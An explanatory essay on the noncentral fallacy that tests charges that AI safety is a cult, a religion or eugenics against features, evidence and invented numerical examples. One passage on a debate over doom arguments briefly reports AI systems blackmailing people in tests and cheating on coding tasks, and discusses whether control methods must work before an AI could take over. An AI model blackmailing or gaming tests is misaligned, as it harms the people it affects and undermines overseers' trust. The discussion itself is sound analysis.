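# The noncentral fallacy ("the worst argument in the world") in debates about AI

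## What the noncentral fallacy is and how to test for it

The noncentral fallacy is the error of placing a person, group or idea in a category with a bad reputation, then judging it by that reputation even though it lacks the features that gave the category that reputation. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander coined the term in 2012, writing as Yvain on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning that also hosted early discussion of worries about advanced AI. His post, *The noncentral fallacy*, also called it "the worst argument in the world", partly as a joke. The philosopher David Stove had run a contest to find the worst argument in the world and awarded the prize to his own entry, and Alexander wrote that he could declare a winner unilaterally too if Stove could.

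The noncentral fallacy is relevant to debates about AI because those debates are full of labels. AI safety is the research and advocacy that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Critics have called it a cult, a religion and a form of eugenics. Few of the people who trade such charges mention the fallacy, so readers have to work out for themselves whether a particular charge commits it. To do that, they need a fairly exact idea of what the mistake is.

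### The 2012 post

Alexander's main example is a proposal for a statue of Martin Luther King Jr. An opponent objects that King was a criminal. This is true in the literal sense, because a criminal is someone who breaks the law and King knowingly broke a law against peaceful protest. But the word brings to mind a typical criminal, such as a mugger or a bank robber. People dislike muggers because muggers act from greed, prey on the innocent and weaken society. King did none of these things, so being a criminal in the literal sense is no reason to think less of him.

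The natural reply, "No, he wasn't!", fails because it shifts the argument from the statue to whether King broke the law, and he did. It is more accurate to reply that King was "the good kind of criminal", but that is very hard to use in front of an audience. Alexander imagines a debater who admits that taxation is theft but calls it good. The opponent then declares that he opposes theft, and the moderator ends the debate. Alexander concedes that in such a setting, a flat "Taxation isn't theft!" may be the best a speaker can do.

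Alexander changed the post's definition of the fallacy in August 2013 after readers complained. In the 2012 version, X belongs to a category whose archetypal member has certain features, and the arguer concludes that "we should judge X as if it also had those features", even though X lacks them. In the current version, the archetypal member "gives us a certain emotional reaction", and the arguer applies that reaction to X even though X is not a central member of the category.

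The 2012 wording treats the error as a factual mistake about X, which anyone can check by seeing whether X has the features of the typical case. It also covers labels with a good or neutral reputation, as in an early commenter's example, "abortion is a medical procedure", which is true but leaves out everything that people on either side care about. The 2013 wording is probably closer to how people think, and it fits cases where X has only some of the bad features. Its weakness is that a strong reaction to an unusual case may not be a mistake, because X may have other features that justify it. The features therefore matter more than the reaction when testing an argument. The reaction is out of place to the extent that X lacks what provoked it in the typical case.

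In some of Alexander's examples the bad features are missing, and in others benefits might outweigh them. His main example of missing features is "abortion is murder". The archetypal murder is Charles Manson breaking into a house and shooting the owner. That is bad because the victim wants to live and has hopes and plans, because family and friends grieve, and because everyone else lives in fear until the police catch him. If murder means killing another human being, abortion counts as murder, but Alexander holds that it has none of these harms. An opponent of abortion can dispute this with a legitimate argument about features, for instance that the loss of a future is the main harm in any killing. Alexander treats "evolutionary psychology is sexist" and "genetic engineering to cure diseases is eugenics" the same way. A theory that posits some psychological difference between the sexes is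 sexist on a loose definition, even if it doesn't claim that men are better or that women should have fewer rights.

"Taxation is theft" works differently. If theft means taking people's money regardless of their consent, taxation shares a feature that people dislike in burglary. But taxation also pays for a government, a compensating benefit that burglary lacks. The mistake is to dismiss taxation because burglary is disgusting, without asking whether the benefit justifies taking the money. Alexander also puts "capital punishment is murder" and "affirmative action is racist" in this group.

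He also puts the burden of proof on the accuser, who has to show that the benefits do not outweigh the harms. *Defending the non-central fallacy*, a reply on the same forum, disputes this with an example from the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer. Huemer imagines a man who funds a charity for the poor by taking money from well-off people in the street at gunpoint. Everyone would call him a thief, whatever he did with the money. Huemer concludes that taxes need a strong justification, as theft does, so it is wrong to tax people for an art museum if it would be wrong to steal for one. This does not mean governments must abolish all taxes, since some thefts are justified, such as stealing bread to survive.

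That is a better argument than the slogan, and it depends on whether taxation lacks consent the way robbery does. A commenter on the essay said it does not, because residents use the roads and police, immigrants choose to come, and most people would not opt out if they could. The essay's author answered that someone who moves to Hawaii knowing that robbers are waiting there has not consented to robbery. By then neither needed the word "theft", and their disagreement was clearer without it.

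### When the label is a fair argument

Alexander allows that the pattern has legitimate uses. Someone may use it to defend a strict rule, such as never stealing even when a theft would do good, because exceptions make the really bad thefts harder to pick out and oppose. Alexander calls such a line a Schelling fence. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* he imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might sensibly want to stop after five. But by then he is 5% less of a pacifist and sees little harm in taking five more, and the same thing happens again after those. A limit that he sets in advance, with a penalty for breaking it, is easier to defend than a fresh judgment at every pill. Someone who uses a label this way is predicting that an exception here will weaken resistance later, and other people can ask for evidence.

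The other use is to expose a possible inconsistency. Taxation shares something with theft, and a person who had never noticed this may need to explain why the two feel so different. *Defending the non-central fallacy* gives a good example, animal farming. Someone who calls it cruelty may mean that torture and child abuse are wrong because they inflict involuntary suffering, and that farming inflicts it as well. Replying that farming is not a typical case of cruelty would miss the point, because the argument rests on the suffering and not on the definition of the word. According to Alexander, once the other person has named relevant differences, repeating "But it's theft!" adds nothing.

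Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever their consequences, are a harder case. In a footnote, Alexander distinguishes their position from the fallacy but says that only a tiny fraction of those who debate these issues have thought that far ahead. He adds a personal opinion, which he admits is controversial, that much of deontology is an attempt to formalize and justify the fallacy. Commenters objected that if someone thinks murder is wrong simply because it is murder, then "capital punishment is murder" is not bad reasoning for that person, and listing the usual harms of murder that capital punishment lacks does not answer it. Another commenter found it suspicious that the acts people call wrong in themselves so often turn out to be harmful.

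The objection is right, but it protects fewer arguments than it might seem to. Econlib's *Moral Parity and the Welfare State* considers the thesis that the same moral rules apply to governments and private persons, and finds that it rules out taxation only for an absolutist, who thinks that no circumstances can justify theft. Huemer's loaf of bread example shows that he is not an absolutist. Even an absolutist has to use a word like "theft" in the same sense throughout the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses "capital punishment is murder" as an example of begging the question. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but some people think execution is justified killing, so an arguer who calls it murder has assumed the answer. An opponent of all killing can avoid this by saying "all deliberate killing is wrong", which is a real position but harder to defend.

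### Typical and marginal members

Alexander's idea of central members has a basis in 1970s psychology. Experiments did not support the older view that a category has a definition and everything that meets it is equally a member. Rosch and Mervis reported that people can reliably rate how well a member fits their idea of a category, and that these ratings predict performance on other tasks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, dogs are better examples of mammals than dolphins because dogs are, on average, more like other mammals. People also disagree about whether borderline items belong to a category at all. Noba's *Categories and Concepts* describes a 1979 study in which the psychologist James Hampton found many items that people only just included or only just excluded, such as sinks, which barely qualified as kitchen utensils.

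The linguist George Lakoff traced some of these effects to the simplified pictures of the world behind words. The pope is an unmarried man but an odd example of a bachelor, because calling someone a bachelor assumes a society where men usually marry at a certain age. Similarly, King is an odd criminal because using "criminal" as a term of abuse assumes that the laws are roughly just.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what a prototype is. Evans and Green (2006), in *Categorisation*, describe an early view that a prototype is a summary of the category's most salient features, and a later proposal that it may be one particular best example. Manson would be such an example, though he is not an average murderer. Rein, Goldwater and Markman, in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, note that research had mostly dealt with categories whose average member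 is also the most typical, and they examine categories in which people consider an ideal member the most typical. If the archetype of a bad category is an extreme case, the label will mislead people about the category's ordinary members too.

*Sticker Shortcut Fallacy*, a later LessWrong critique, rejects the idea of centrality. Al Capone may be the prototypical criminal, yet he was convicted of tax evasion. Asked for a typical theft, a record company might think of illegal downloads, and a 19th-century anarchist might think of landed property. Nobody who makes the argument will admit that the case is noncentral, so anyone alleging the fallacy ends up asserting it. A commenter replied that people who disagree about where a category ends can usually still agree on the order from clear members to clear nonmembers. The experiments on ordinary nouns favor the commenter, though political words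 are surely harder to order. Either way, the essay's practical advice is good. It suggests asking why the categorization matters and what anyone would learn from settling it.

### Related fallacies

Several older fallacies overlap with this one, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classification of fallacies is disputed. The closest is the fallacy of accident, which applies a general rule to a case whose special circumstances make the rule inapplicable. The textbook chapter *Informal Fallacies* gives the example of calling surgeons criminals because they cut people with knives. That label is false, whereas King was a criminal, and the error in Alexander's example is in what the arguer infers from the word. Some LessWrong readers thought Alexander had merely renamed the fallacy of accident, and one can treat King as an exception to the rule "criminals do not deserve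 statues". But Alexander also explains why people overlook the exception.

Other readers took it for poisoning the well. Alexander answered that poisoning the well involves two separate facts, as when someone mentions that King was a plagiarist and then asks what the audience thinks of his civil rights policies. The noncentral fallacy needs only one fact and a misleading category, and people often fool themselves with it. Guilt by association is a closer match, and Alexander once drafted a revision of the post under that name. But the phrase usually refers to actual ties, such as friends or donors, and calling King a "criminal" can damage his reputation even if he has no tie to any mugger. *The Central Fallacy* names the converse move, which excuses a typical member of a bad category by pointing to a harmless fringe one.

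Some disputes about words still matter. If a rule attaches a penalty to a word, it matters a good deal whether the word applies. Walton and Macagno (2015), in *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, complain that people dismiss arguments over definitions as quibbling, when in law a definition can have large economic consequences.

### A test in five steps

Alexander gave no checklist for identifying the fallacy, but his examples and his critics' amendments suggest one. "Capital punishment is murder" is a useful example to test it on because the result is mixed.

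1. State the definition under which the label is true. Here it is "the deliberate killing of a human being". If murder means unlawful killing, the label is false of a lawful execution, and *Sticker Shortcut Fallacy* suspects the slogan of slipping in the claim that executions ought to be unlawful. Alexander has little patience with the legal definition as an escape from the argument. He compares it to defining a criminal as someone who breaks the law and is not Martin Luther King.

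2. List what makes the archetypal member bad. For a Manson murder the list is the one above: the victim's wish to live, the lost hopes and plans, the grief of family and friends, and public fear. It is best to write this down before looking at the disputed case, since otherwise it is easy to remember only the features that suit one's side.

3. Check each feature in the case at hand. A prisoner facing execution usually wants to live and has plans and a family, so most of the list is present. Public fear is doubtful, though wrongful convictions give innocent people some cause for it. *Revisiting Non-centrality* recommends setting out similarities and differences with plus and minus signs and writing "arguably" beside anything contested, because a list keeps a conversation open where the verdict "fallacy" tends to end it.

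4. Weigh any benefits. Supporters say that executions reduce crime and bring some relief to victims' families. Both claims need evidence. Someone who thinks all deliberate killing wrong in itself can decline this step, but should say so.

5. Restate the argument without the label and see what survives. In this case something does: "The state kills people who want to live, and the benefits are too small or too uncertain to justify it." That may be right or wrong, but it is an argument. The case against King's statue comes out as "King broke a law against peaceful protest, so he deserves no statue", which would persuade almost nobody.

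Part of a charge often holds up when tested. In his draft revision, Alexander considered the claim "racial profiling is racist", with airport security checks in mind. He thought profiling escaped most of the objections to the Ku Klux Klan but was still belittling and offensive to the people it singled out, and he advised stating that objection directly. A critic who points out that a case is noncentral but skips the remaining steps has not refuted the argument, and could dismiss nearly any abstract argument the same way.

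### A numerical example

Labels can still carry information, even though the test replaces them with the features they should convey. *Defending the non-central fallacy* points to earlier work that treats fallacies as weak evidence, meaning patterns of argument that prove nothing but can still shift a probability. An example with invented numbers, which describe no real group, shows roughly how much.

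Suppose 1,000 groups fit a loose definition of "cult", such as an intense group with a charismatic leader and unusual beliefs. Suppose also that 200 of them are typical cults of the kind people fear, and that 90% of these isolate members from family and friends, compared with 5% of the other 800. Then 180 typical cults and 40 other groups isolate their members, for a total of 220. If all one knows about a group is that it fits the loose definition, the chance that it isolates its members is 22%. Someone who commits the noncentral fallacy hears "cult", pictures a typical one, and puts the chance at 90%.

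If groups outside the definition isolate their members at the same 5% rate as the atypical groups inside it (again an invented figure), learning that the label applies to a group raises the chance of isolation from 5% to 22%. In that case, a worried parent would still be right to look into it.

Now suppose that someone does look, with a check that catches isolation 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among the 1,000 groups it will find 176 of the 220 that isolate their members and miss 44. The other 780 also come up clean, so 824 groups pass, and 44 of those have the problem:

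44 / (44 + 780) ≈ 5%

Passing the check lowers the labeled group's chance of isolation from 22% to about 5%. It also lowers the chance that the group is a typical cult from 20% to about 7%, so it is mildly reassuring about the other things people fear in cults. For an unlabeled group, passing the same check lowers the chance of isolation from 5% to about 1%. The difference between the labeled and unlabeled groups therefore shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 4.

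The better the inspection, the less an outsider needs to rely on the label. If the group hides things well and the check catches isolation only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of isolation only to about 16%, and the label remains nearly as informative to an outsider as it was before the check.

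## Testing the charge that AI safety is a cult or a religion

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, injuring no one. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* A federal complaint alleges that he wrote about a plan to kill Altman and about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

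On the day of the attack, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent techno-optimist, posted a photo of Charles Manson on X and wrote: "Proselytizers of an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility for violence committed by ...". The post was part of a wider verbal attack on "doomers" such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to the rationalist community. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent AI (AI smarter than all of humanity) would kill everyone.

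The charge predates the attack. Cade Metz's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, August 2025) profiled the rationalists and quoted Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard. Epstein asked, given the billions at stake and the group's "eccentric vision", "how much more cult-y does it have to be" to count as a cult, and answered, "Not much." He added that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to "ignore their common sense about problems in the here and now" and attend to "some fantastical future".

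In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) finds the same structure in warnings about AI and in religious prophecies of the end of the world, and infers that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy".

None of the three mentions the noncentral fallacy. Whether they commit it depends on what they take the label to prove.

### Andreessen's comparison

Manson is also Scott Alexander's archetypal murderer, and the photo makes clear that Andreessen wanted readers to picture Manson's cult. But Manson was responsible for his followers' murders because he directed them, and nobody has produced evidence that Yudkowsky directed anyone to attack Altman. Yudkowsky denounced the attack, as AI safety advocates overwhelmingly did, and insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". The suspect had cited Yudkowsky's influence in a podcast interview in January, which is a real connection,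 but a much weaker one than Manson had with the followers he directed to kill.

Andreessen could have made a better argument by dropping the word "cult" and saying that these ideas might lead someone to violence. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want all work on superintelligence to stop, if necessary by bombing data centers, as Sigal Samuel notes in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. They want governments to do this, but an unstable listener might act alone. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said after the attack that such ideas "do have consequences", according to NonZero Newsletter, and Tech Policy Press published an argument that less apocalyptic language would reduce the risk of violence.

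The claim that warnings about AI push some people to violence could well be true. Supporting it would require a comparison with the very large number of people who have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody. It would also apply to any cause whose supporters think lives are at stake, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. It gives speakers a reason to choose their words carefully whether or not AI is dangerous, since a true warning can also push someone to violence.

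### Ten warning signs

People fear cults because cults cut members off from family and friends, give leaders unchecked power, punish those who leave, and abuse those who stay. Epstein mentions none of this in his first remark. He cites money, influence and an eccentric vision, which the early space program also had. His second remark comes closer, since a group that stops its members from using their common sense harms them, but he would need to show that the rationalists do this.

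The label also has at least three possible targets: a particular small group, the rationalist community of several thousand people, and the claim that advanced AI is dangerous. Evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

A rationalist answered the Times article on LessWrong by checking the whole community against ten warning signs of a cult. The writer used the first list Google returned, to avoid picking a convenient one.

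| Warning sign | The writer's answer |
|---|---|
| Authoritarian leaders without accountability | No. The community has no central organization and no leadership team. |
| No tolerance for criticism | No. Effective altruists ran a contest with prizes for the best criticism of their own movement. |
| Secrecy about money | No. GiveWell, a large effective altruist charity, publishes its records and a page of its mistakes. |
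| Unreasonable fears of conspiracy and persecution | No, apart from some wariness of journalists. |
| People who leave are always wrong | No. "Post-rationalists" usually stay on good terms with the rest. |
| Abuse of members | Some incidents, including sexual harassment, but no pattern and no cover-ups. |
| Books, articles or other records of the group's abuses | No. |
| Members never feel good enough | Yes. Many feel guilty about not being rational or altruistic enough. |
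| The leader is always right | No. Every rationalist the writer has met disagrees with Yudkowsky about something. |
| The leader is the only source of truth | No, for the same reason. |

Some of these answers are strong. For example, a movement that pays for criticism of itself is unlike the groups people worry about. Other answers are weaker. The one on abuse gives no figures. The writer also seems to have misread the seventh sign, which is that abuses by the group have been documented, and replies that rationalists don't dwell on abuse by their critics. On the natural reading, the community meets this sign, because journalists and former members have written a good deal about abuses in and around it. On the sign about unreasonable fears, critics would say that the fear of AI is unreasonable, and a list of warning signs can't settle whether they are right.

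One commenter answered the same list as a Mormon might, saying that Mormons hold regular votes of confidence in their leaders, admit that prophets have made mistakes, encourage questions and believe in personal revelation. This imaginary Mormon fails one or two signs at most, and the commenter suspected that every group does, including the reader's employer. The objection is a good one, because if members of harmful groups would give the same cheerful answers as members of harmless ones, an outsider can learn very little from the answers.

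Another commenter thought that such a thorough denial was what one would expect from a cult. This objection is much weaker, because a group that isn't a cult would deny the charge too. Others agreed that the community is not a cult but said that it keeps producing cults. Testing that claim requires evidence from outside the self-assessment.

### The abusive groups

The best evidence comes from Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan is a rationalist who knew many of the sources personally, and the ten interviewees with ties to the groups were not a random sample. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless, and describes three harmful ones.

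The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, are connected to six violent deaths. They tended to drop their old friends, and several interviewees said the main sign that someone had joined was that they disappeared from the internet for some months. Black Lotus, a camp at Burning Man, had a dominant leader. When a follower objected to his behavior, he would consult several others and send whichever one took his side to talk to the objector. Interviewees described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs.

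Leverage Research, an organization that tried to build a complete theory of psychology, fits the stereotype less well. Former members told Brennan that it had no single wrongdoer. Its researchers lived together, dated each other and got their meals, therapy and friendships from the organization. Some research groups held debugging sessions, in which a trainer who might be having panic attacks from her own sessions analyzed another member's mind for hours. Other groups stayed more or less normal. Some people found themselves helpless after leaving, though Brennan gives little evidence that anyone tried to punish them for it.

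These groups have the harmful features to varying degrees, and "cult" reasonably describes the Zizians and Black Lotus. The word does not fit the wider community well. Brennan calls that community "remarkably functional", and Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. But Brennan holds the community partly responsible, because its founding essays promise more than they can deliver and attract people in trouble who want an authority to fix them. Other rationalists also avoided Leverage's members at parties or interrogated them, which isolated them further.

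Brennan has no rate for comparison, so it is unclear whether half a dozen is a lot. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". A fair test would compare the number of abusive groups per thousand members among rationalists with the number in, say, churches or yoga communities. On this evidence, someone thinking of moving into a rationalist group house should ask about that particular house. Brennan suggests some practical signs to check: whether residents have friends elsewhere, whether the group does anything with an external measure of success, and whether people spend ten hours at a stretch discussing each other's feelings.

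Beliefs about AI did play a part. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs were the core of the problem, whereas academics often treat a cult's beliefs as an excuse for control that works by other means. If humanity's survival is at stake, almost any sacrifice can seem justified, and even washing the dishes can seem extremely important. But the same belief helped one depressed, unemployed resident of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, a lot. He told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed, and he learned to program.

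All this affects how much weight to give the community's agreement, but it doesn't bear directly on whether AI is dangerous. Brennan observes that people can come to believe nonsense if everyone they meet already believes it. Agreement among a hundred rationalists who learned to worry from one another is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent judges. This is no reason to give the rationalists' arguments less weight, because anyone can check them.

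Some people came to worry about AI through something other than the rationalist community. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, the blogger ZMD cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks and has put the existential threat above 50%. Hinton presumably did not get this view from Yudkowsky's fiction. Metz replied that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him. They do, and their disagreement is a better reason for doubt than how the rationalists live.

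### "Religion" as a bad name

Critics who call AI safety a religion may only be relying on religion's reputation for belief without evidence. Metz came close to doing this in The New York Times when he called the rationalists' concerns "near-religious" and their conference center, Lighthaven, a "temple". He also compared their reading group to Bible study and described their winter solstice celebration, with its songs about technology and space. A group can have rituals like these and still be right about a danger. Holding the belief on authority or revelation, whatever the evidence, would count against it.

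ZMD asked Metz why the article used the word "near-religious". Metz answered that nobody knows how to get from existing AI to a system that could destroy humanity, and that the argument therefore takes "a leap of faith". ZMD objected that an uncertain argument is different from faith, and cited METR, an AI evaluation group, which had found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz said that trends can stop, and that METR had also found AI tools slowing programmers down. In August 2025 this was a reasonable dispute about evidence, and the word "religion" added nothing to it. Since then, however, AI agents have begun finishing software tasks that take skilled people a day or more.

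Calling a concern religious doesn't insult everyone. A commenter on the interview noted that many Times readers are religious and might take "near-religious" to mean only that the concern is morally demanding and about ultimate things. Epstein, who trained as clergy for congregations of atheists, applies the comparison to the tech world generally in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, not only to those who fear AI. The fallacy requires a listener who thinks badly of the category, so the same sentence may mislead an atheist engineer but not a churchgoer.

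Thelot gives a more detailed argument, in which stories of the end times begin with a corrupt world and a prophecy, pass through trials to a moment when humanity's survival is in doubt, and end with a rescue and a utopia. In the matching story about AI, human bodies are frail, AI will transform life, jobs disappear, a superintelligence might kill everyone, researchers solve the problem in time, and abundance follows. But Thelot illustrates the rescue with scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit planets, and astronomers who found one heading for Earth would tell a similar story. If true and false warnings both fit the pattern, a warning's fit with it is not a reason for policymakers to care less.

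### Failed prophecies

A better argument relies on the track record of past prophecies. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years or in 200, and that people will get heaven if they prepare and death or worse if they don't. Briggs thinks most arguments for large investments in AI safety research have this form. He gives them almost no weight because humanity has heard many such claims and all of them have been false so far.

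The argument can be made without mentioning religion: "Predictions that an all-powerful being will soon arrive and bring either paradise or ruin have always failed, so this one will probably fail." Briggs did not offer it as an insult, and said he wanted to point out the resemblance, not to talk anyone out of working on AI.

Briggs's critics mainly disputed his reference class, the past cases he used as a track record. One suggested grouping AI with warnings that sounded wild but were right, such as a physicist's warning about atomic weapons in 1942, a doctor's warning about a new disease in January 2020, and an Aztec scout's report in 1519 that strangers had landed in giant boats. Briggs replied that he meant something narrower than dramatic change, a godlike being whose arrival brings heaven or destruction depending on what people do beforehand. The same critic doubted that the failed predictions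 were independent, since many descend from Christianity, and a hundred predictions from one tradition should count as closer to one mistake than to a hundred.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post that collects replies to the "doomsday prophet" charge, adds an argument from survivorship bias. Nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would see only failed predictions whether the risk had been high or low. This is right about extinction but answers only half of Briggs's argument. The other half concerns predictions that a god would arrive and bring paradise, and survivors would have noticed if one of those had come true.

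In the same post, Will Petillo proposes counting only the warnings that many relevant experts supported. His list, which he admits he compiled from memory, includes overpopulation, which he scores as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war, which he scores as real or probably real dangers that people averted or reduced. It is hard to verify that a disaster would have happened without the effort to prevent it, and the ozone hole was never likely to kill everyone. Still, sorting warnings by expert support is sensible, and warnings about AI have a fair amount of it. A commenter defended the pessimistic induction by using new machines as the class instead, arguing that most of them break down early when run at full power and that most promises that "this time will be different" turn out to be hype. The commenter allowed that an AI catastrophe could happen but asked how anyone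 could be 90% sure of it.

A rough calculation shows how much the track record can prove. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials:

(0 + 1) / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.5%

Suppose someone then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is imaginary. The odds rise from 1:201 to 20:201, a probability of about 9%. The figure of 20 is invented, and the formula assumes that nothing else distinguishes AI from the earlier cases. But even with the least favorable reference class, the record gives a low starting probability, and specific evidence can raise it substantially. How far depends on whether one trusts one's own assessment of that evidence. Briggs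 mostly doesn't trust his, because followers of failed prophets also found their arguments convincing. One commenter who works on AI safety replied that the field reasons better than most believers in an imminent end, and that people should not distrust their own reasoning merely because others with superficially similar beliefs disagree.

### Claims that nobody can test

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the way doomers argue. They focus on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose method they call "more theology than science". The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether the doomers are right.

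Unlike most people who use such words, the essay explains what it means by "theology": the book theorizes about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, relies on long chains of abstract reasoning and parables, and makes no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. The word doesn't mean that the book is wrong or that it sounds religious. The essay adds that it would be unfair to dismiss the two men by "simply calling them religious leaders". Its argument would lose almost nothing without the word "theology".

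Barnett and colleagues base their main objection on current AI systems, which millions of people use every day and rarely if ever catch plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior proves little, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison people, which is possible but unreasonable to believe without specific evidence. When AI systems misbehave, for instance by blackmailing people in tests or cheating on coding tasks, Yudkowsky and Soares count it as a sign of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues think such behavior looks all too human.

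There is some tension in this, because if ordinary friendly behavior counts against the theory, the theory is testable and is doing badly. Barnett and colleagues would presumably say that the theory's defenders keep reinterpreting it to fit whatever happens. That is a criticism of the defenders, and it could be correct.

Commenters replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weaker ones is poor evidence of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods for controlling AI must work the first time an AI is strong enough to take over. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between AIs that can and cannot do this. They compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and expect AI to pass through a similar middle range in which people can find and fix problems.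 Much of the real disagreement is about whether that middle range will exist, and experience with increasingly capable systems should help settle it.

Another reply, from an earlier argument on LessWrong, is that untestability is a problem for both sides. If optimists and doomers expect the same events right up to the catastrophe, neither can refute the other in advance. That holds for a given pair of theories, but it doesn't excuse a theory that would fit any outcome. Even the false claim that the sky is green can be tested, unlike the claim that it may or may not be green.

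An untestable claim can still be true, but great confidence in one should raise suspicion. Samuel reports that Soares puts the chance of disaster above 95% and Yudkowsky at 99.5%. The objection is much weaker against someone who thinks the chance is 10% and wants more research, a common position in AI safety that the book does not represent. Samuel's own complaint is milder. She found the doomers' story and the rival view of AI as a normal technology so all-encompassing that she could hardly hold both in mind, and she recommends examining the assumptions, evidence and values behind each.

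### Moynihan on inherited ideas

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan accepts more of the religious comparison than most defenders of AI safety do. He is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, so he is hardly neutral, but his parallels are more exact than Thelot's. Late medieval theologians worried about a God of unlimited power, and they distinguished what God could do from what he does within a moral and natural order. Moynihan sees a similar contrast between unaligned superintelligence, which ignores human values, and aligned superintelligence, which shares them.

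Moynihan then asks what an idea's religious origins prove about it, and turns to a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is illegitimate because it is a secular version of Christian prophecy. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress arose because the apocalypse failed to arrive, which left people free to think of history as their own work. In Blumenberg's account, progress took over a role that prophecy had left empty, and people then expected too much of it, such as that it would reveal the purpose of history. Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and accepts that an idea can have religious origins and still be sound.

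He also thinks the comparison hides a difference between apocalypse and extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order by punishing the wicked and rewarding the good, whereas extinction ends that order and leaves nobody to judge anything. People who fear extinction don't expect to be vindicated by it, which makes it odd to call their fear a disguised faith.

Moynihan does find a remnant of religion in people's hopes for AI. Some expect an aligned superintelligence to supply a final answer to every human problem, and think humanity should then lock in that answer and spread it across the universe. He regards this as an old promise of paradise, and a dangerous one, because people who believe perfection is within reach may act rashly to get it. One of Briggs's commenters suggested that people's fears may be similarly distorted, because the familiar story of a single godlike being may distract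 them from less dramatic possibilities, such as an economy that gradually stops needing people.

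## Testing the charge that AI safety is eugenics

Alexander's 2012 post contains a short dialogue about the slogan "genetic engineering to cure diseases is eugenics". One speaker agrees, since eugenics can mean any attempt to improve the gene pool, and asks what is wrong with it. The other replies that Hitler practiced eugenics, and so did scientists who sterilized Black women without their consent. The first speaker asks what was wrong with what they did, and the second answers that they killed millions of people and ruined lives. Curing diseases does neither. The second speaker admits this but objects again that it is eugenics.

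The word "eugenics" gets its reputation from coercion, forced sterilization, killing and the ranking of races. Francis Galton coined it in 1883 for the project of getting the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer. From 1909 until 1979, California sterilized people it considered unfit, and Nazi Germany used the program as a template, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*.

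### The TESCREAL paper

The best-known version of the charge comes from *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres in the journal First Monday. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven ideologies that they say drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI as capable as a person at almost any mental task.

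| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually "posthuman". |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, preferably under free markets. |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon overtake people and change the world beyond recognition. |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. |
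| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is one of the most important things to reason about. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. |
| Longtermism | The future could hold so many people that shaping it matters more than almost anything happening today. |

Torres has given four reasons for treating the seven as one bundle: they all came out of the eugenics tradition, their members overlap, they all promise a technological utopia, and they have great influence in AI. Torres added a practical reason at a public discussion, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, saying that lists of affiliations kept interrupting the draft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism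 and has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

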